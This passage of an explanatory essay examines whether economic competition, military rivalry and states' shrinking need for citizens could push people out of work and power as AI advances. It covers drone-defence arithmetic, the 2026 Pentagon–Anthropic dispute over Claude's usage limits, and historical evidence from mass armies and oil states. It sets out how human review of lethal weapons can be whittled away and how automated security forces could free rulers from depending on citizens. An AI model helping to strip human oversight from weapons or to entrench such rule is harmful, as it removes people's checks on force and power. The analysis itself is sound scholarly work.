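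An agreement to limit automation would have to include every firm. If five of the ten firms agreed to maximise their joint profit, they would cut their automation only to 52.5 per cent, and the others would carry on as before. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that even an agreement among all ten would last, because each member would gain by breaking it. One firm's layoffs harm each rival too little for that rival to bother negotiating, and firms can't easily check how much their rivals have automated. Retaliation comes too late, because a firm that has rebuilt its operations around AI won't undo the change. Negotiations between a firm and its own workers don't solve the problem either, because other firms bear most of the lost sales.

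Checking may be easier than they suggest, since large companies often publish their headcounts and a government could demand better records. A more basic limit is that the agreement would protect profits rather than jobs, so even a successful one would slow displacement without preventing it. In this example, the ten firms would still choose to replace people in 35 per cent of tasks, and in all of them if fitting AI in cost nothing, because the saving exceeds the lost sales.

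The result also depends on what happens to the people who lose their jobs. If they moved to better-paid work, spending would rise and competing firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely because workers displaced in the past have suffered large, lasting earnings losses. Falling wages would weaken the incentive to automate, but mainly by making workers poorer. More productive AI would strengthen the incentive because each firm would hope to win customers from its rivals, but those gains would cancel out once they all automated. The sign of excessive automation would be profits falling alongside mass layoffs. In March 2026, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accepted that displacement had not been large or fast enough to produce this pattern.

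### Human services, dividends and transfers

Some work is valuable because a person does it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, where audiences pay to see human struggle and achievement. Computers have long played better chess than any grandmaster, but people still follow the human championship. Korinek and Suh call roles such as priest and judge "nostalgic jobs", which a society might keep for people even after machines could fill them. With enough such jobs, wages could keep rising even if full automation were possible.

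Restrepo doubts that much work is protected in this way. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a far better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. His argument is persuasive for medicine, where patients mostly want to get well, but much less so for sport. Human services also need customers with money. Actors, coaches and therapists living in one town could work for each other, but they would have to buy food and power from the automated economy, and they could only pay for them by selling to outsiders who owned something valuable.

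A government could keep more work for people by holding back automation. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, a government that wanted wages to grow as fast as possible would start doing this in year 14. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would lose nearly all the output it could have had. A country with no rivals might accept that loss, but a country that had to keep up with an automated neighbour would find it much harder to do so.

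The remaining replies propose other sources of income, since wages may collapse. Restrepo expects most income to go to the owners of computing power, and suggests either sharing it through a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a universal basic income would raise living standards without changing any firm's reason to automate. It might increase automation, because extra spending would attract new firms and leave each one with a smaller share of the lost sales. Giving workers a stake in their employers would help only slightly. In the ten-firm example, even if the firms gave all their profits to their workers, each would still automate about 64 per cent of its tasks.

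Dividends or transfers could keep people comfortable after they stopped earning wages, as long as owners kept control of their property and states kept paying. Thompson and colleagues worry that the shareholders of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power, which might affect both wages and redistribution. Having a job would not guarantee influence either. Restrepo points out that today's economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working. In the AGI economy he describes, "we would not be missed", even though many people might still have pleasant and decently paid jobs.

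### The job market in late 2026

None of this was visible in overall employment by the end of 2026. US unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs since May 2023 that companies had blamed on AI. That is roughly one for every 800 people in the US labour force, over three and a half years. Goldman compared this with 319,000 construction jobs from building data centres, so AI may be creating more jobs than it eliminates for now. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that only about 1,200 of the layoffs came in October, and that the damage was concentrated in a few fields such as marketing, graphic design and customer service.

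Goldman's count of AI-linked layoffs could be too high or too low. Faisal notes in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (2026) that Goldman has not shown how it arrived at the figure. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the count leaves out companies that simply stop hiring. Faisal also cites a Stanford study from August 2026, which estimated that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. Lichtenberg reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026) that people who lose jobs exposed to AI take about five weeks longer to find another, and that those aged 35 and over fare worst.

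Goldman's economists think AI's main effect on jobs is still to come. They estimate that AI could displace one worker in 11, and that companies have usually put off such layoffs until a recession, as Lichtenberg reported in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026). They expect another year of little hiring or firing. Sceptics quoted in Lichtenberg's *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (2026) reply that bosses keep staff for reasons largely unrelated to output. If so, competition is weaker than the displacement argument assumes, at least when the economy is doing well. But even the loss of one job in 11 would be far from full displacement.

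Low unemployment is also weak evidence that full displacement won't happen. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, wages rise slightly before they collapse, so the early years look much like business as usual. Labour's share of national income is a better gauge than unemployment, because everyone could have a job while wages fell behind output. But labour's share also declines slowly under business as usual, so a small fall would not show which path the economy was on. It would help more to know which tasks AI can finish without help and how much it costs to run.

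Progress on the first has been rapid. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its AI agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent seven months earlier. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. This unevenness keeps people valuable, because somebody has to do the work the agents can't. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar gap in the software industry. AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match.

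Using AI is also still expensive where it is most useful. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. That figure may cover many agents working at once, so it isn't comparable to one worker's wage, but the AI is helping a highly paid person who still has a job.

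## Why would military rivalry push people out of defence and industry?

A country that held back automation to protect jobs would end up poorer, and might also lose a war to a hostile neighbour that automated. Dafoe's military-economic adaptationism is the general form of this worry, and much of the case for premise 2 (that competitors who keep people in their roles fall behind) depends on it.

### How rivalry selects

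Dafoe proposed the thesis in 2015 to settle an argument among scholars of technology. Some older writers treated technology as a force that had its own direction and carried people along. Later historians and sociologists, known as social constructivists, looked closely at particular inventions and found people making choices, pursuing rival designs and running into dead ends. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the answer depends on the scale, because researchers usually find choice when they study daily decisions and a direction when they study centuries.

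He thought the pressure to copy a more successful rival could explain both. A group can adopt whatever technology or way of life it likes, but it needs resources to survive and more to spread. Other groups want the same land, capital and trade. People can therefore choose freely for decades or even centuries, but the choices that last are those that help a group compete.

Military rivalry can have this effect without frequent fighting. Wars are rare in any one year, though common over several centuries, and Dafoe thinks most of the pressure comes from anticipating them. He calls this "vicarious selection", a term he borrows from a historian of aviation. Aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel so that they don't have to crash one aeroplane after another. Similarly, a general staff can study other countries' wars and buy new weapons before it loses a war of its own. This also makes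 the thesis hard to test, because a ministry that automates for fear of defeat looks much like one that automates because its generals favour automation for its own sake. Dafoe accepts that a critic could credit ideology instead of competition.

Dafoe's clearest case is Japan. For roughly 250 years under the Tokugawa shoguns, samurai stood at the top of a feudal society, and the government gathered gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns. Historians dispute how completely Japan gave up firearms, but it certainly fell far behind Europe. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships, demonstrated their cannon, and gave the Japanese white flags to raise if they wanted him to stop. He promised to return with more ships. Fifteen years of upheaval ended in the Meiji Restoration, whose leaders sent people abroad to learn Western industry. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed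 Dafoe, suggested that the sea had let Japan choose its own course for two centuries, and that a country on the Asian steppe would have had far less choice.

Japan survived by changing, and those changes ended the samurai as a class. The new government raised an army of conscripts in 1873 and abolished the samurai's stipends in 1876. Rivalry can push a group out of defence in this way while the state that the group served becomes stronger.

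In *War and Technology* (2016), the historian Alex Roland gives a well-known reply to this sort of reasoning, which is that new technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. *Why do we need social singularity?* uses the image against scenarios of gradual disempowerment, and argues that they include only feedback that speeds the process up and leave out resistance that might slow it. Dafoe answers that competition forces people through the door. Both descriptions fit Japan. The shoguns did make a choice, and their successors still had options after 1853, but most of those options risked foreign domination.

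Resistance to automation may also be weaker in defence than elsewhere. Workers who lose their jobs to robots have a reason to object, but soldiers' families may be glad if a robot goes to the front instead.

### Too little time to approve every shot

An army might let weapons fire without human approval partly because approval can take too long. Suppose 50 attack drones fly towards a base at 50 metres a second, and the base detects them 5 kilometres away, 100 seconds before they arrive. If a single operator needs 10 seconds to check each target before approving a shot, they can approve only 10 shots in that time, and the other 40 drones get through.

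Five operators would solve the problem. The base needs N × a × v / d operators, where N is the number of drones, a is the seconds per approval, v is the drones' speed and d is the distance at which the base detects them. Five hundred drones flying at 100 metres a second would require 100 operators. Since an attack could come at any hour, the base would need about five people to fill each post around the clock. These estimates are too low, because they assume an operator can approve the last shot at the moment the drone arrives. If an interceptor takes 30 seconds to reach its target, each operator facing the original 50 drones has time for only seven approvals, so the base needs eight operators instead of five.

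A faster solution is to approve the whole group at once. An operator looks at the screen for 10 seconds, decides that it shows an attack, and lets the system fire at all 50 targets. Somebody still decides whether to shoot, but nobody checks whether one of the dots is an ambulance helicopter. The next step might be to approve firing at everything that enters a certain zone in the next hour, and then at anything that matches a description written in peacetime. An army can reduce review in this way for years before dropping it altogether, and at each stage it can truthfully report that a person authorised the weapon.

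Militaries have automated some narrow defensive tasks for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which entered service in 1980, can find, track and shoot at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor may have only seconds to respond. Autonomy is also easiest to justify against missiles and drones, since they usually carry no people.

But speed can also harm a military. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Such losses weaken the side that causes them, so rivalry favours human review as long as the errors it prevents matter more than the time it takes. Better AI would leave fewer errors to prevent, and faster weapons would make each second more valuable, so both would favour less review.

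An attacker can usually choose when to strike, so it has less need to hurry. Its reasons for making weapons autonomous are the number it has to control and the risk of jamming, both of which matter greatly in Ukraine. The Ukrainian defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones in 2025, or more than 12,000 a day. Each of these small aircraft normally needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam, and a pilot who spends the whole flight steering it by video from an onboard camera.

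In a March 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar described software that flies a drone over the last part of its route after a pilot has picked the target. The software raised the share of drones that hit their targets from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent, so one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. An army that rejected the software on principle would need several times as many drones and pilot hours to do the same damage.

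Both sides in Ukraine also get around jamming by flying drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them. The pilot controls the drone through the cable, which radio jammers can't block. Jamming alone therefore doesn't force an army to give up human control, although the cable adds weight and limits range. But each drone still needs a pilot, so the number of pilots still limits how many drones an army can fly at once.

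Ukraine aimed to field about 15,000 ground robots in 2025. Most carry ammunition forward or wounded soldiers back, while some carry machine guns or explosives. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that it had taken a Russian position and captured soldiers using only drones and ground robots. People steered those machines remotely, and people also repair and load them, choose nearly all the targets, and hold the trenches. Because Ukraine was short of soldiers, its robots have mostly done jobs that were too dangerous or that it had too few people to do. This is good evidence that an army under pressure will give machines any task they can do, but weak evidence that rivalry pushes out willing soldiers.

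### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the United States, limits on autonomous weapons became a legal dispute in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events, based on the court's opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and his department then ordered its removal within 180 days.

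In its public statement, Anthropic called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital and wrote that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". It objected that current AI was not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and it had offered to work with the department on improving reliability. That objection would weaken as the technology improved, though Anthropic's demand for proper oversight might remain.

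OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon on the night the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, according to Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026). This may not simply be a case of a less scrupulous firm replacing a more scrupulous one, because OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists three red lines, one of which rules out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Pentagon agreed with the principle of human responsibility for the use of force and already reflected it in law and policy. The Pentagon may have objected less to the limit itself than to a supplier that might enforce it against the Pentagon's wishes.

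The courts have disagreed about the case. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld Hegseth's supply-chain decision by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute about whether the contract covered an ongoing overseas operation had also left the department unsure that Claude would work when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important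 operations.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) considered a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

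Anthropic estimates its losses from the designation at billions of dollars, which gives other suppliers a strong reason to avoid a similar confrontation. This kind of selection can happen within one country, through a customer's purchases, long before any army fights a stronger one. But the government can reverse this pressure, for example if a new defence secretary accepts Anthropic's terms, whereas no US election would remove an advantage that a foreign army had gained from autonomous weapons. The appeals court decided that the department could exclude a product it might not be able to rely on, and did not decide that the country needed autonomous weapons.

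### Why a long war rewards automated factories

Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. Trevithick (2026) reported in *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon* that it will advance the use of autonomous and robotic systems across the armed services. Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also set up its own component of the command. A memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the memo also required guidance on military careers in robotics by 4 December. The command is still a plan, and it would create jobs for people who run the machines.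 It also needs legislation, although the memo's signatories wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act.

The command's official mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying or exhausting expensive things with cheap ones. Suppose an attacker sends 100 drones that cost $30,000 each, and the defender fires a $1 million missile at each one. The attacker spends $3 million and the defender spends $100 million. Even if every missile hits, the defender can't sustain this for long.

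Hegseth's planners named their project after the Battle of Agincourt in 1415, where English archers with longbows defeated a larger French force in armour. Vincent points out that France went on to win the war. By then it had a standing army, regular taxes to pay for it, and good artillery. This fits the view of the military historian Trevor Dupuy. As the Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare* explains, he thought innovation was crucial but doubted that technology by itself had decided success in battle, with the hydrogen bomb as a possible exception. A better weapon may win a battle, but in a war lasting several years, the ability to keep replacing losses matters more.

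Slower production matters more the longer a war lasts. In a simple example, two countries each start with 100,000 drones and lose 20,000 a month. One has automated its factories and makes 20,000 a month, so its stock never falls. The other has kept its factory workers because it values their jobs, and makes 10,000. It still has 70,000 drones after three months, which may be plenty, but none after ten. In the Second World War, the United States built roughly 300,000 aircraft and Japan fewer than 80,000, a gap that Japanese pilots could not have made up for with any amount of skill or courage.

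Most of the factories that matter in such a war belong to the civilian economy. A drone needs motors, batteries, chips, plastics and electricity, and so do cars and washing machines. Ding and Dafoe (2023) argue in *Engines of power* that general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer have changed war more than narrow inventions like the aircraft carrier. Their effects are broad and slow, and many come indirectly, through higher productivity in the rest of the economy. If AI follows this pattern, its largest military effect may come from ordinary factories, warehouses and power stations rather than from autonomous weapons.

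Civilian automation then becomes a security matter, so even a government that refuses to arm robots might find its military leaders worried by its limits on warehouse robots or its protection of factory jobs. In 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, a 2018 interview, Dafoe contrasted AI with nuclear energy, which was useful but not crucial, so a country could do without it and not lose much. AI seems likely to improve every part of the economy, so a country that gave it up would lose much more.

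Many governments subsidise farms and shipyards that could not survive foreign competition, because they don't want to depend on imported food and ships in wartime. These subsidies seem to count against the argument, since they protect inefficient industries for the sake of national security. Once robots could produce the food and ships, though, governments would still have a security reason to subsidise domestic production but no longer one to keep the farmers and welders.

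The industrial route penalises a country for keeping people in their jobs, which is different from keeping them alive. The slower country in the example could automate its factories and support the former workers with the factories' earnings. This would probably slow its growth, but perhaps not by much.

### How hard does war select?

This argument assumes that a country suffers badly if it falls behind, and modern experience gives good reasons to doubt that. In the 80,000 Hours interview with Dafoe, Wiblin objected that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, so fear of invasion hardly affects its housing policy. Dafoe agreed that military competition had declined a lot, but replied that warnings about losing ground to an adversary still move governments to reform. He gave the example of Britain's electricity supply. Britain long preferred small local power systems, which suited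 its tradition of local democracy. The strain of the First World War showed how expensive this was, and in 1926 Parliament created a national grid. The example is modest, because without a grid Britain faced expensive electricity rather than conquest.

Conquest has become rare. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal found that 66 of the 207 states that had existed since 1816 had lost control of their foreign policy to another state, most of them by force. Few of those forcible takeovers came after 1945. North Vietnam conquered South Vietnam in 1975. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, but a foreign coalition restored Kuwait's independence within seven months.

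Fazal's explanation, like her numbers, is a problem for adaptationism. She found that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were the most likely to die, and she credits the decline in state deaths since 1945 largely to a norm against conquest that the United States upheld. If location and norms matter this much, war has removed many states for reasons that had little to do with how well they organised their armies or factories.

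Plenty of inefficient states have survived. North Korea is far poorer than South Korea and has outlasted the Soviet Union, which once supported it. It has protected itself with a huge army, China's help and, since 2006, nuclear weapons. Iceland has no army and relies on its NATO allies. A country with a reliable deterrent, or an ally that has one, needs only enough force to ensure that an attack would do the attacker more harm than good. It could then keep people working in its factories for their own sake, even if a rival produced more, because the rival still could not invade safely.

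Dafoe's idea of vicarious selection could reconcile these facts with his thesis. States may rarely die because they copy their rivals in time, as Japan did. If so, counting the states that died misses most of the pressure. This reply needs separate evidence that threatened governments change faster, and *Technological Change and the International System* provides some. It uses more than 90,000 observations of how quickly countries adopted twenty key technologies over two centuries, and finds that they adopted faster when power was spread among more rivals rather than concentrated in a few states. This supports the claim that rivalry speeds up adoption, but it doesn't establish that a country that held back would have suffered serious harm.

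The behaviour of the strongest countries is also hard to explain by fear of conquest. The United States is the most secure large state, with two oceans, nuclear weapons and weak neighbours, yet it is building a command for autonomous warfare. Perhaps it fears for its allies or its influence in Asia. Habit, industrial lobbying and enthusiasm for new weapons may also matter. An agreement could ease a fear that both sides share, but it would do less to weaken the other motives.

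### Could AI weaken these protections?

Nuclear deterrence depends on a country's ability to strike back after an attack. Missiles are safest on submarines, because an enemy can't find them there. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of his 2018 interview, Dafoe warned that better sensors and image analysis might reveal most of these submarines, even without further progress in AI. A country that could no longer hide its missiles would fear losing them in a first strike, which would give it a reason to launch more quickly. That would bring back the pressure against human review in nuclear launch decisions, where it would be most dangerous.

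Better missile defences could have a similar effect. A country whose industry doubled every year would, after ten years, have about a thousand times the output of a rival whose industry had stood still. No great power has had an advantage close to this over another. The leading country could afford enormous numbers of interceptors, underwater sensors and drones. But its rival could deter it without matching its strength, because even a few warheads that got through would destroy a few cities. The leader would therefore need a nearly perfect defence, and would have to trust it without a realistic test. The weaker side could also use AI to hide its submarines or add decoys to its missiles.

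A rival might also win without giving anyone a reason to use nuclear weapons. It could sabotage networks, harass shipping with unmanned boats, take a disputed island, or buy influence with the output of its factories. No government could credibly threaten nuclear war over the loss of an export market. Deterrence protects a country's existence much better than its share of the world's wealth and influence, and a country could lose most of that share without facing an invasion.

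Alliances and norms depend on what strong countries are willing to do. The United States might defend an ally that contributes soldiers, bases or industrial goods, but could lose interest once machines supplied all three. If the norm against conquest rests largely on American support, as Fazal argues, it could weaken for reasons unrelated to AI. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine severely tested that norm. Ukraine survived as a state with a great deal of foreign help, but lost much of its territory.

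The faster the gap between automated and unautomated countries grew, the sooner the remaining protections would fail. The sea protected Tokugawa Japan for about two centuries, during which shipbuilding and gunnery improved slowly by modern standards. If Binder's estimate of an industry that doubles every year is roughly right, a country that held back would have years rather than centuries to reconsider. It might also find catching up harder than Japan did, because the gap would double with each year of delay.

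## Would a state still serve citizens it does not need?

A government that automates its army and factories to keep up with a rival will also need its citizens less. Premise 3 is that institutions serve people largely because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even democracies depend on people voluntarily paying most of their taxes, taking government jobs and joining the police. Dictators don't have to win fair elections, but they still need people to staff their security services. The need for citizens' cooperation may do more than voting to keep governments responsive, and it is easy to overlook because every state so far has had it.

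### Taxpayers, officials and soldiers

Taxes give a government a financial reason to look after people. Suppose a state spends $100,000 on a child's schooling, which raises the child's lifetime earnings by $500,000. If the state takes 30 per cent of those extra earnings in tax, it gets back $150,000, more than it spent. If competition from machines holds wages down and the same schooling adds only $50,000 to earnings, the state gets back $15,000. Voters may still want schools, but the government would no longer have this financial reason to fund them.

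Officials have some freedom in how they apply the rules. A clerk who thinks an order is wrong can delay it, leak it or resign. Officials can also take bribes and build up their own power, so Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to welcome AI systems that do neither. Replacing officials with these systems would improve a good government, but it would also remove thousands of people who might have resisted a bad one. If AI systems also drafted and interpreted the law, citizens might be unable to challenge a decision without an AI to explain it to them.

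Soldiers and police restrain a government in two ways. The government can't badly mistreat the groups it recruits them from, because the soldiers and police might overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. They can also refuse particular orders. In March 1917, troops in Petrograd shot demonstrators on a Sunday. The next day whole regiments mutinied and joined the crowd, and the tsar abdicated that Thursday. But refusal has to be widespread to work. In May 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The following month, his troops helped to clear the streets under a new commander.

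Even partial automation would make refusal less effective. If holding a capital city takes 20,000 police and machines take over nine-tenths of the work, the ruler needs only 2,000 willing people, and can pick them from one region, party or family. With full automation, the ruler might need only the few people who control the software. Designers could build refusal into the machines, so that a police robot would not fire on an unarmed crowd whoever gave the order. But governments may not accept equipment that can refuse their orders. The US appeals court that sided with the Pentagon against Anthropic treated Claude's built-in restrictions as a reason to doubt its reliability. A ruler planning a crackdown would have a much stronger motive to remove such restrictions.

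Citizens have also kept revolt as a last resort, but better surveillance could let the police find the organisers of a protest before it begins. However, *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of research on why democracies arise and last, notes that autonomous weapons may become cheap enough for groups outside government to obtain. Governments might then still have to appease their citizens, but terrorists and criminals could get the same weapons.

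### Did mass armies bring political rights?

The sociologist Charles Tilly gave the classic account of how this dependence shaped European states. Rulers needed men, money and supplies for war, which their subjects were reluctant to give up. Taking them by force was expensive, so rulers bargained, and over several centuries they conceded parliaments, courts and eventually public services. Kulveit and colleagues rely on this account when they trace mass education and broad political rights partly to the state's need for capable workers and motivated soldiers.

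"Anarchy as Architect", by Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), applies Dafoe's adaptationism to the internal structures of states. It argues that rivalry favours the structures that make a state strong, and that which structures do so depends on the technology of the time. If that is right, the industrial age may have rewarded states that could call on many willing workers and soldiers, and a later technology could reward states that do without them.

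There is good evidence that technology has changed how many soldiers states need. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) collected figures on the armed forces of thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They argue that an army of millions would have starved before the railway, because armies had to live largely off the land they marched through. The averages below cover only years when a great power was at war.

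| Century | Average size of forces | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Onorato and colleagues compared the size of each country's forces before and after three dates to find out when the change came. Forces grew sharply after 1859, when an army first made major use of railways in a war, and shrank after 1970, when modern cruise missiles were arriving. They found no clear jump after 1789, although many historians credit the French Revolution with inventing the nation in arms. Countries with more railway track also mobilised more people, and countries with cruise missiles mobilised fewer. The railway result is more reliable, because governments seldom built extra track in expectation of a war but may well have bought missiles because they already wanted smaller armies.

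It is harder to show that the need for soldiers brought rights. Von Knebel reports that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. One explanation is that a ruler's promise to reward soldiers later is more believable if the soldiers can vote. Britain fits this well. Before the First World War about four in ten British men could not vote, and in 1918 Parliament gave the vote to nearly all of them and to many women.

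But the history of other countries shows that mass armies and democracy can develop without each other. Prussia adopted universal conscription in 1813 but had no elected parliament until 1848. Russia adopted it in 1874 but had no elected parliament until 1906, and the Soviet Union later had one of the largest armies in history and no free elections. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, but did not conscript a mass army until 1916.

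Tilly's account has other critics. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* questions whether foreign threats make rulers extract more from their subjects, since leaders who face rivals at home will take all they can anyway. Spruyt, in *War, Trade, and State Formation*, treats Europe as the reference case but stresses that states elsewhere formed quickly and under heavy outside pressure. Tilly saw that many former colonies got weapons and military aid from the superpowers, so their rulers could build strong armies without bargaining much with their citizens. This exception supports the displacement argument, because machines would also let rulers build armies without that bargaining.

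### Why did the rich give way?

Taxes are a sharper test than voting rights because they can rise and fall from year to year. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, who also co-wrote the study of mass armies, examined when countries tax the rich heavily. According to The New Rambler Review's *Taxation as Compensation*, the top income tax rate in advanced economies that mobilised for the First World War rose from 4 per cent in 1913 to 63 per cent in 1920, but it rose only modestly in those that did not mobilise.

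Scheve and Stasavage's article *The Conscription of Wealth* uses difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in one group with the change in another to remove influences that affected both equally. It also finds that, in the absence of war, neither universal suffrage nor left-wing government went with large increases in progressive taxation. They explain the result by fairness, arguing that people think a state that conscripts the labour of the poor should also take the money of the rich. But in an interview for Stanford News Service's *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, Scheve said that democracies raised these taxes much more than other countries did. So the need for soldiers seems to have worked partly through elections, and Kulveit and colleagues may separate the two kinds of influence too sharply.

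Wars also leave debts, so governments may have taxed the rich simply because the rich had money. Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, addressed this problem by comparing places within Britain, which shared the same war debt but did not all lose as many men. He mapped the home addresses of 839,626 British war dead and estimated the death rate among conscripts in each of the 509 constituencies of England and Wales. For each extra percentage point in that death rate, left-wing parties gained about 0.47 percentage points of the vote in elections between 1918 and 1935. MPs from constituencies with heavy losses were also more likely to vote for progressive taxes, and the effect was strongest among Conservatives, whose party traditionally opposed direct taxation. Tchaouchev accepts that the need for money probably mattered as well.

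A government's need for investment could also work against the poor. *The unequal rise of progressive taxation revisited* finds that countries where war had badly damaged factories and buildings raised taxes on the rich much less, because they wanted to encourage investment in rebuilding. Even millions of veterans could not always get the taxes on the rich that fairness seemed to require when their government badly needed capital. In an automated economy, governments would depend more on the owners of capital and less on everyone else.

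Taxes on the rich have since fallen along with the size of armies. The top US income tax rate was 91 per cent for most of the 1950s and is now 37 per cent. The fall has many possible causes, including the ease of moving money abroad. But Scheve does not expect the high rates to return, because he thinks drones and professional soldiers will probably fight future wars.

*Is democracy a fad?* (Garfinkel, 2021) offers a broader economic explanation, drawing on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Landed aristocrats had much to fear from democracy, because voters could divide up an estate without ruining it. Factory owners had less to fear, because dividing up a car factory would wreck it and they could threaten to build the next one elsewhere. They also gained from public schools, which trained their workers, and lost heavily when those workers went on strike. Urban crowds and conscript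 armies made refusing reform even riskier.

Automation would undo most of the economic conditions that favor democracy. Strikes would be pointless, owners would profit little from schools, and a large population living on welfare might demand far more redistribution than workers do. States have existed for about five thousand years, but democracy has been common for only two hundred, so Garfinkel would bet against democracy surviving the coming centuries. He admits, however, that theories of why democracy spread are hard to confirm.

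Von Knebel thinks fear of revolt was probably not the main reason for democracy, because countries where many citizens own guns are not noticeably more democratic. But gun ownership is a poor measure of how dangerous a revolt would be. The crowd in Petrograd won because the soldiers changed sides, and most of the weapons that mattered belonged to the state.

### Are oil states a good comparison?

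Some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, already get much of their money from oil or mineral rents rather than from taxing people's work. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI could put every government in this position. Once machines produced nearly everything, governments would tax AI companies and the firms that use them, and would get no return from investing in people. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia.

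Oil-rich autocracies have treated their citizens very differently. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that were desperately poor around 1970 and later had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year. Oman built public services quickly, and its child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea the president's circle kept the money, and infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers with oil will neglect their people unless they fear losing power. The sultan of Oman faced an armed rebellion when he took over in 1970.

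Drago and Laine don't find this reassuring. A ruler who buys off the population under threat can stop paying once the threat has gone, and AI surveillance and armed drones might end the threat for good. Their reasoning is sound if we assume, as they do, that rulers have no other reason to be generous. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) describes a future in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, though he calls it a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome.

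Scholars also dispute whether oil harms democracy at all. In "Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?" (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that most studies compare oil-rich countries with other countries at one time, or over a few recent decades. A country might rely on oil because bad government had already kept other industries from growing. Haber and Menaldo instead followed countries over time, using data from as far back as 1800. They found that greater reliance on resources was not associated with more authoritarian government, and in many of their tests it was associated with slightly more democracy.

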